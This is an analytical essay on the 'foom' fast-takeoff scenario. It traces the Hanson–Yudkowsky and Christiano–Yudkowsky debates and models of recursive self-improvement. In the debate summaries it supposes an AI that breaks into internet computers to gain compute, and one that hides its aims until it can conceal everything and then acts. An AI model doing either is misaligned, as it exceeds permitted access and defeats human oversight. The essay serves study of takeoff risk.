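# The "foom" scenario and the case for a dedicated AI safety movement

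## What "foom" means and where the idea came from

"Foom" is an informal name for a scenario in which a single AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version does the research better and improves itself again. Within days or a few months, the system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, too quickly for rival developers to catch up or governments to react.

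The word "foom", which is not an acronym, became common after the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the scenario on a blog in late 2008. The foreword to their collected posts, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), defines "foom" as general AI systems improving their own capabilities "very quickly". Most people who use the word mean more than that, which causes much of the confusion about it.

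*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to *superintelligence*, however long it takes. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a measure of "far": the gap between the AI and the best human should be twice the gap between the best human and the median one.

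*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The term covers AI systems that design and train their successors in a laboratory, as well as programs that edit their own code. If this loop greatly accelerates AI progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, whether it is sudden or gradual and whether it involves one system or many. A *software intelligence explosion* runs on a fixed stock of chips, so all the improvement comes from better algorithms, data and code. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, focus on software because a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

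*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Takeoff speed matters for alignment because it determines how long people have to find and correct mistakes in those goals.

### Speed, continuity and locality

The usual picture of foom combines three claims, which are that takeoff is short, that progress jumps above its earlier trend, and that one system outgrows all the others. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

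The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a scale for takeoff speed, which the research group AI Impacts summarises: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For policy, the exact duration matters less than whether institutions can respond in time. A *sudden takeoff* ends before institutions can notice, decide and act. A *gradual takeoff* spreads over years, and people use weaker systems widely before stronger ones arrive.

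Progress can be extremely fast without being discontinuous. A *discontinuity* is a jump far above the earlier trend. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with world output over the last 10,000 years. On the scale of millennia, the Industrial Revolution looks like a sudden explosion, yet a single curve whose growth rate keeps rising fits the whole record. Guns also developed without a discontinuity, starting out worse than crossbows and improving over centuries through many small inventions. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity because a chain reaction does not occur at all until several breakthroughs come together.

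A takeoff can also be *local*, meaning that one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining such a case, in which a company called UberTool keeps its self-improving tools to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. When he later listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky replied that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". The worry is that a local takeoff could give someone a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition.

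In the strict sense, "foom" means a takeoff that is both sudden and local. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in one week on its developer's own machines, while every rival stayed where it was, would clearly qualify. This would be a discontinuity compared with the trend of the preceding years, although an engineer watching hour by hour might see a smooth curve. Whether progress is continuous always depends on the trend it is compared with, which is one reason arguments about continuity tend to repeat without being settled.

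*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder case. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months, and a Chinese rival that steals one of its models in February 2027. OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, has AI as good as the best human researchers by August, and reaches superintelligence in December. The takeoff lasts about nine months and involves no single leap. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. This multiplier rises to three by January 2027 and to four with automated coding.

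The later factors come from the companion forecast, where Kokotajlo and Lifland put them at 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers, 250 for one vastly better than them, and 2,000 for superintelligence. By their estimate, the last step, from the superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence, would take human researchers 95 years on a fixed stock of hardware. At 250 times human speed, it would take under five months. But if coding is automated in March 2027, their 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and they say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

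The scenario is fast enough for foom, but it falls somewhat short of a sudden takeoff because officials notice what is happening and a committee of government and company people votes on whether to slow down. It isn't cleanly local either, since several developers stay in the race. Still, the faster the takeoff, the more a small head start resembles a local takeoff, because a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability. In November 2027, OpenBrain has AI vastly better than the best human researchers, while a firm three months behind on the same path would have AI that only matches them.

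The story also has a single leading company partly because of when the work began. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he and his co-authors started writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the story would have meant rewriting most of it. He now thinks a close race is more likely. He also expects a longer timeline, with a median of two years from full automation of coding to superintelligence and about a one in five chance that it takes more than roughly ten.

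If AI took over AI research gradually over a decade, with a dozen firms in several countries trading the lead and the world economy growing faster every year, this could still be an intelligence explosion, and the world might be unrecognisable by the end. But it would not be foom, because no system would outgrow the rest and people could spend the early years studying weaker versions of what was coming. People disagree about whether that would be enough to make the decade safe.

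### Why "slow takeoff" is not slow

Much of the literature calls the alternative to foom a "slow takeoff", a term that has misled many readers. The usual definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the world economy will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year it takes more than two decades. By this definition, a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest sustained growth the world economy has ever had, followed by even faster growth. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

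Christiano and Bostrom also use "slow" differently. Christiano applies it to a takeoff that lasts a few years, which Bostrom calls "moderate." Bostrom reserves "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries.

The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls the term a misnomer. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within a year after that. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, but one would still not want to ski down.

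Defenders of slow takeoff are making a claim about the period *before* very powerful AI. Christiano thinks that weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones appear. He does not claim that progress will be slow after that. A continuous takeoff may even bring superintelligence sooner. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, the total time to superintelligence is shorter, other things being equal.

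Economic output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up so little of the economy that it barely affects total output until it is about to become transformative. Growth would then rise suddenly even though the technology had advanced slowly. Yudkowsky, in a reply to Christiano, rejected the idea that growth would soar at all. He mainly expected it to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone died within seconds, in which case the takeoff would never appear in the statistics. "Gradual" and "sudden" are better words than "slow" and "fast", if only because they direct attention to how much time people have to respond.

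### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is much older than the word. It is usually traced to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966), which later writers tend to date to 1965. Good began by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the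 twentieth century.

Good's date was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The bigger problem is that the argument establishes little. A machine that can design a better machine may find the next improvement harder than the last, which Good does not consider in the passage. He also gives no reason there to think that the explosion would take days rather than decades, or that it would happen in one place.

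Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the idea that the change would be very fast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making that prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a runaway change beyond any hope of control, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterwards. He also thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

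Vinge expected a sudden change, as in foom, but he did not tie it to a single system. His routes to superhuman intelligence included large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Locality seems to have become prominent with Yudkowsky. He says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, and he developed the idea in writings from about 2000. A seed AI is a first system, slightly better than people at solving problems in general, that designs better and better successors and quickly far exceeds human ability. Yudkowsky later broadened this view. In a 2017 reply quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he said he would now talk about "capability gain" in general, with recursive self-improvement as only one input. Programs that played the board game Go had just improved at an impressive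 rate without being anything like a seed AI.

The debate with Hanson began on 12 November 2008 and was largely about whether a small project could outpace everyone else. Hanson, the sceptic, titled one of his posts "AI Go Foom". They debated live in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky published a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The report starts from Good's paragraph and treats local and distributed explosions as separate possibilities. So even the best-known proponent of foom did not define an intelligence explosion as necessarily local.

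Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider audience. In its diagram of takeoff, progress changes pace at two points. The first is when AI reaches the human baseline and begins to improve much faster. The second is the "crossover", after which AI does most of the work of improving AI. Christiano and others have since redrawn the curve so that it bends upward well before the human baseline, and much of the technical disagreement is now about the period before that point.

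Hanson has never thought foom likely, but in 2017 he argued that it was the main reason to work on AI risk early, before any visible harm. If he is right about both, the case for a *dedicated safety movement* (people, funders and organisations who work on AI risk as a cause of its own, apart from ordinary product safety) depends on an improbable event. Others hold that the case never needed foom, or no longer does. How likely foom is and what that likelihood means for a safety movement are separate questions.

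## Why some researchers expected a sudden takeoff and others did not

No AI has yet redesigned itself from human ability to superintelligence, so both sides of the foom debate have argued from other examples of growth, such as species, economies, inventions and a nuclear reactor. Most of the case for a sudden takeoff comes from blog posts that Yudkowsky published in 2008. Hanson answered him at the time, and again in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the longer version of *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He and Yudkowsky debated it in a long online chat in September 2021.

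### Optimisation that improves the optimiser

Yudkowsky starts from *optimisation*, by which he means any process that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection does this slowly and blindly, and human engineers do it much faster. A random arrangement of car parts would almost certainly not roll, so a working car is evidence of optimisation.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that optimisers have hardly ever improved themselves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but they did not change how natural selection works. Cells and sexual reproduction were rare exceptions, and in his view each began a new era in the history of life. People have likewise accumulated science and technology with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Writing and the scientific method help people think somewhat better, but nobody has yet redesigned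 the human brain.

A self-improving AI would break this pattern, because each improvement to its design would also make it better at designing. Yudkowsky compared this to earning interest on bonds. If a person holds a fixed sum in bonds and spends the interest, the total interest received grows linearly, y = mt. If the person reinvests the interest, the total grows exponentially, dy/dt = my, because growth depends on what has already accumulated. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would contain a chain of such feedback loops. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the chain should either die out quickly, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or explode. He had summarized this the day before, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, as "flatline, or FOOM". He thought a gradual takeoff was very unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly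 the right strength.

Yudkowsky also used the argument against people who extrapolate existing trends. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his objection to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds that think a million times faster than people, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. He argued that the trend reflects how much thinking people put into the problem, so it should change when the amount of thinking changes. But Alexander notes that progress would not speed up a millionfold, because other inputs would become the bottleneck.

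Readers found a weakness in the bond comparison as soon as Yudkowsky published it. One pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation fits a slow takeoff as well as a fast one, and asked why he did not estimate it. Another noted that Yudkowsky had said no mathematics could predict the trajectory, and asked how he could then be confident that it would not be gradual. Yudkowsky replied that he only needed to rule out a narrow target, because the speeds at which humans can follow events are a small part of an enormous possible range, just as temperatures that support life are rare in the universe. The reader answered that an AI does not start at a random point in that range. People do all the early work of improving it, perhaps for years, so it starts out at human speed. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address this point, which Christiano later made central to his own.

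Bostrom gave the question a cleaner form in *Superintelligence*. In his formula, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. In symbols, dI/dt = O/R. While people do the work, O depends mainly on how many of them there are and how good they are. Once the AI does most of the work, O grows with I, and the outcome depends on R:

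- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and the doubling time may be a day or a decade.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case the equation reaches infinity on a finite date, at which point it has stopped describing anything real.

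Feedback can produce a flat line, an explosion, or any speed in between, so predicting which one requires a claim about recalcitrance. Yudkowsky took his evidence from evolution. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans, and it did not seem to need exponentially more time for each further step in intelligence. Researchers have since used data to try to estimate the equivalent quantity for software.

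Hanson doubted Yudkowsky's underlying theory of history and argued in June 2008, before their main debate, that its predictions could be checked. If changes to the optimiser matter most, growth should have accelerated most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from 3.8 billion to 600 million years ago. Perhaps two of them fitted the second group, and none fitted the first. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry had each raised growth rates by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should have had by far the largest effect. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson conceded that the fossil record is poor. The comparison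 doesn't refute Yudkowsky's theory, but it leaves his ranking of historical causes with little support.

### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect jumps in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one easier, which in turn makes a third easier. He now described farming as the start of a cascade. Settled farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also allowed some people to spend their lives on a single subject. He suspected that the ancestors of humans had gone through a similar cascade, falling up the stairs, as he put it, while the pressure from natural selection stayed steady.

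In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes its input. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built under a sports stand at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At k = 0.9994, a single fission leads on average to a chain of about 1,700 before the chain dies out. At k = 1.0006, which the pile reached on 2 December, the chain grows without limit. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so the 57th layer would have a far larger effect than the 56th.

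The example shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. One reader objected that Fermi could predict which layer would matter because he had a precise model, and that Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact, since neutrons can keep splitting atoms but a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code. The story also counts against foom in one respect, because growth past the sharp threshold was slow enough to control. Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes while the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, and still had time to watch the instruments and shut the reaction down.

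Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He expected the decisive insight for AI to come when a system could do AI theory as human researchers do. Such a system would need to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and the real foom would begin only then. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* drew the more reassuring conclusion that people may have years or decades of warning if nothing explosive happens until an AI can rewrite the textbook.

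### What human brains suggest

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as slight evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a few last changes to a design can turn a modest mind into a powerful one. Only humans have built cities and spacecraft, yet by his figure the two species share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. A human brain is only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex only about six times as large.

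He also argued that small genetic differences in brain design must matter more than all the advice in the world's self-help books, because no amount of training in how to think will turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein. If such a small difference in design separates an average mind from a brilliant one, an AI might go from one to the other quickly. Developers who waited for a recognisably average AI before worrying could miss that stage.

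Christiano admitted that the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument for a sudden takeoff. He answered that natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees survive and breed, not skill at science or engineering, so easy improvements to their technological ability could lie unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will look for such improvements all the time. Alexander compares natural selection to a company that designs brilliant products for years without hiring any salespeople. Its revenue leaps when it finally opens a sales department, but a company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople from the start and never had such a leap available.

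Christiano's answer depends on developers finding the easy improvements. In a forum discussion titled *Are there simple changes to chimps*, one reply granted that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved, but said the question was whether people would overlook the equivalent changes in AI. Christiano also thought his answer was somewhat weaker for differences among humans, because natural selection came closer to favouring technological talent in people than in chimpanzees.

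Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that a deliberate search for general ability should follow a different path from evolution, but not that the path would therefore be smooth. He argued that if a modest number of genetic changes gave humans so many abilities at once, then designs that can improve this way exist, and AI developers might come across one. That seems right, but it does not show that they will find one before anyone builds widely useful systems. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with evolution deserves little weight as evidence.

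### Spare hardware

An AI could also take off suddenly by gaining access to computers that are already running. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned, which is too slow to be called an explosion. It then learns to break into poorly protected computers across the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, fifty years of work would take five, and every later improvement would run on the larger stock of machines. The brains of human ancestors, by contrast, took about five million years to grow fivefold.

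The speed of individual processors was another unused advantage. A nerve cell fires perhaps 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a huge number of things at once, and that a correctly designed AI could think at high speed on a medium-sized cluster of computers. Computers had improved faster than people's understanding of how to use them for thinking, so the right algorithm might produce a large jump in capability as soon as somebody ran it.

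In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that jumps of this kind occur mostly in neglected fields, where a large team at a rich company can make rapid progress on a problem that only a few programmers had worked on before. He expected investors to put so much money into AI that skilled labour would be the main shortage. Developers would then already have made most of the easy gains, including those from using available hardware. An AI that runs on a large share of the world's best chips also has less to gain by taking over other people's computers. The argument from spare hardware is strongest when a breakthrough comes early, in a neglected field, and it weakens as spending grows.

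### Many parts, leaks and trade

Hanson thought the idea that a small team could race ahead of the world had already been fairly tested. In 1962, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at improving computers. His team built an early version of the modern office, with hypertext, email, video conferencing and the mouse, and showed it to about a thousand computer professionals in 1968. In Hanson's view, these were close to ideal conditions for a runaway loop of tools that improve tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The team had never become radically more productive, even at making tools.

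Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough to build a tool. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of makers and users accumulates over time. If intelligence is like this, no single discovery will put one AI far ahead of the rest, because no single team can produce all the insights needed.

Hanson listed about fifteen factors that let one competitor pull far ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins bring more resources. They shrink when rivals can copy each other, share technical standards, or buy from each other, since a supplier gains from its customer's success. The first form of life appears to have eliminated every competitor. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, Hanson argued, because information leaked more easily, and he thought this was a good sign for the future.

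Hanson also expected rapid change. Yudkowsky understood Hanson's extrapolation from earlier growth spurts to mean that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation. But Hanson rejected the idea that one machine or company would grow while everyone else stood still. Yudkowsky objected that the forecast gave the same doubling time for very different innovations. He thought a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points might double the economy every seven years or so, while a superintelligence would need much less than a month.

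Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example by arguing that an improvement counts only if it is used to make further improvements. In *Recursion, Magic*, another of the 2008 posts, he observed that faster office work does not lead to better office tools, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind if the mouse had never existed. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains. Yudkowsky also thought that a single large mind has advantages over a crowd of smaller ones. He reasoned that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other do not equal one who has read every paper and can connect their contents directly.

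Hanson pictured an AI as a product with many components, subject to the usual economics of products, while Yudkowsky pictured a mind that could be improved as a whole. Engelbart's failure is a single case and is better evidence about office tools than about AI, so it does little to settle their disagreement. The argument about leaks is more general, but it holds only if copying keeps pace with the takeoff. Rivals who need six months to reproduce an advance can stay in a ten-year race, but they can't act as a check on a system that transforms itself in a week.

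### Weaker versions first

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has nearly as large an effect on the world. This argument does not depend on how many parts intelligence has. He applied it to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, so research will speed up in stages.

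One reason to expect a gradual takeoff is economic. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would probably have bought a less capable system that could still transform the world and earn enormous profits, and investors who saw the opportunity would have taken it. This reasoning lies behind Christiano's forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Alexander reported that Christiano, though a spokesman for the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

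Christiano's view fits the general record of technology, which AI Impacts examined. Its researchers took a measure of progress, such as the range of a weapon, and extended the past trend forward. They measured the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of ordinary progress that would have produced the same jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large discontinuities are extremely rare across technologies and that none of the arguments its researchers had seen gave good reason to expect one in AI. They still called the question open, since many people who had thought about it disagreed.

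The method requires judgment in choosing a measure and in extending the trend. Alexander illustrates why the choice of measure matters with an AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a benchmark paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The two years look the same on a logarithmic graph, but people living through the second would hardly call it gradual. A low base rate of jumps is a reason to ask for good evidence before predicting one, but it offers limited guidance about a technology that might do its own research, which no earlier technology did.

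### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage, in a weary and often scathing tone. His main complaint was that the essay assumes smooth progress by default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. He argued that something with nearly all of an invention's ideas seldom has nearly the same effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing techniques but, he said, still broke the trend in how well programs played.

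Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to answer Christiano's claim that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before a great one. Reactors with neutron multiplication factors of k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 are nearly identical, but the chain reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from poor methods of improving their own thinking to building crude AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. The mediocre self-improver might similarly appear only a month before the great one. He said Christiano's essay assumed, without giving a reason, that "before" meant years.

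Yudkowsky also explained why good technology might have no visible effect on the economy. Regulators and institutions delay the use of new inventions, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up its arrival. An AI with dangerous aims could also change its behaviour greatly after a small increase in ability. If it could hide 95 percent of what it was doing, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, but once it could hide everything, it might act.

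These points weaken the case for measuring takeoff by world output more than they weaken Christiano's view of the technology. If bureaucracy holds back useful AI, the four-year doubling of output may never happen even though AI ability improves steadily. The point about concealment is more serious, because it concerns the period in which people are supposed to learn from weaker systems. But it assumes that those systems already have aims they wish to hide, and the argument about takeoff speed does not show that they will.

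Christiano then asked Yudkowsky to think about the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. He argued that the AI must at that point be improving AI about as fast as humans do, which was something like one doubling in usefulness a year. He saw no reason for the AI to overtake people when its own doubling time was ten seconds. The AI might make the whole field twice as fast, then double its speed again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would all fit within a year, so even his gradual takeoff ends in a very rapid phase.

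Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison meant much. He asked when human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested measuring how much computing power a task requires each year, which Yudkowsky thought interesting but not obviously relevant. Christiano also described a case in which he himself would expect a sudden takeoff. If people refused or were unable to use AI in AI research for a long time, and then started, the accumulated gains could arrive all at once.

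Christiano has the stronger argument on this point. The reader of *Hard Takeoff* who said that AI starts out at human speed made the same point. Yudkowsky's view holds only if AI contributes almost nothing to research until it crosses some threshold and then contributes an enormous amount. The reactor and the human brain show that such thresholds can exist, but they give no reason to expect one in AI's contribution to research.

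### How the predictions have held up

Each side has claimed that the progress of AI supports its view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that events had refuted Hanson's expectations of narrow, specialised systems and smooth progress. He cited AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, and DeepMind's protein-shape prediction program AlphaFold 2. In the same exchange, Christiano said that Yudkowsky's views, to the extent that they implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020, had been "much more wrong than right".

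Hanson's predictions about how AI would be built have fared badly. He expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has advanced far faster than brain copying. He also titled a 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", after a project that tried to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. The success of large neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data, has confirmed his doubts about Cyc. A single network can now translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a separate module for each task.

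Yudkowsky was wrong about the route as well. He imagined a program that understands and rewrites its own source code, and he thought a medium-sized cluster might be enough to run it. The code of a modern language model is short. Most of its ability lies in billions of learned numbers that neither people nor the model can simply read and edit, and training them takes enormous numbers of processors working in parallel. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* predicted almost exactly this in 2008. The reader expected a small program that people had already optimised well, and a mind made up of a vast number of learned coefficients. The reader thought such an AI would have trouble improving itself directly but could still help to build a better successor. Yudkowsky was right, though, that AI would work fast, as trained models write much more quickly than any person.

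Yudkowsky said in 2021 that general abilities had come from simpler methods than he had thought necessary. He counts this error in his favour, because itוput the preceding years even further from Hanson's view than he had expected. But the same fact is a problem for his account of what comes next. In his comments on *Takeoff speeds*, he mocked the idea of an AI that generalises widely enough to matter economically but not widely enough to improve itself and end the world. He called it a "weirdly specific scenario" and asked what kind of AI that could possibly be. Chatbots and coding assistants are now very much like that, though they have come nowhere near to doubling world output in four years.

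Coding assistants provide the clearest test, because the two men disagreed about them at the time. Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had appeared "one day at a surprisingly high base level". Christiano replied that it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He expected coding assistants to start out bad and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming, some time before any catastrophe. So far this has happened. Programmers at AI companies have used such tools for several years, so mediocre help with AI research has come much more than a month before any explosion. Yudkowsky's defenders can still say that today's tools fall below the critical threshold, though nobody has said where that threshold lies.

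AlphaGo remains disputed as evidence. Christiano suspected that progress in Go would look unremarkable on a graph that accounted for DeepMind's spending, but he conceded that he did not know the history in much detail. In a later conversation, he said Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump and asked him whether neural networks had made a noticeable break in the progress of chess programs. A sudden gain that follows a sudden increase in spending supports Yudkowsky on whether outsiders will be surprised, and Christiano on whether the same thing can happen in an industry where everyone already spends heavily.

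Hanson's view of locality has held up better. Several companies now build broadly similar systems, and ideas spread between them through publications, departing staff and imitation. Christiano's forecast of investment has also held up well. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky to expect trillions of dollars of spending on AI research and hardware, largely in hope of future profit, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since risen much closer to that level but has not reached it. The prediction about world output is still untested, since output has not yet doubled within four years or within one.

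Some believers in foom have responded by separating it from present-day AI. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence with zero to thirty person-years of research. The takeoff would be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. The essay acknowledges that this is wildly different from what has happened with large language models, and contrasts it with the millions of person-years that the scenario in *AI 2027* implies for the same transition. Because nobody has built this kind of AI, the development of neural networks doesn't rule the prediction out, and their successes since 2008 are hardly evidence for it.

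## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to design better AI. Economists and AI researchers have since turned the question into a condition that they can, at least in principle, test with data. Most of them start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

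### The condition for acceleration

A group that includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio has applied this model to AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, roughly the amount of useful work AI does on a given stock of chips, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With a lower λ, the gain is smaller because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ × A^(−β). If research effort stays fixed and β is 1, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles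 in quality, so a field that relies on people has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting for E makes the growth rate c × A^(λ−β), where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, each improvement lowers it, so the software still gets better but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

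The ratio λ/β, called the *returns to software research* or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so four times as many automated researchers can start on the next round. At r = 0.5, the researchers must quadruple cumulative effort to double their number. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1.

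### A worked example

Suppose research effort is proportional to the software level, parallel work carries no penalty (λ = 1), and software has no ceiling. Suppose also that the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
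| 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 1.07 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |

At r = 2, progress is clearly explosive, and the equation reaches infinity after about 20 months. An r of 1.07 also meets the condition for explosive growth, but progress speeds up much more slowly. The first five doublings take more than two years and make the software 32 times as efficient, while the doubling time falls only from six months to five. Progress would become ten times as fast after about ten years and 51 doublings. By then, the software would be more than a quadrillion times as efficient, and it would very probably have hit some limit long before.

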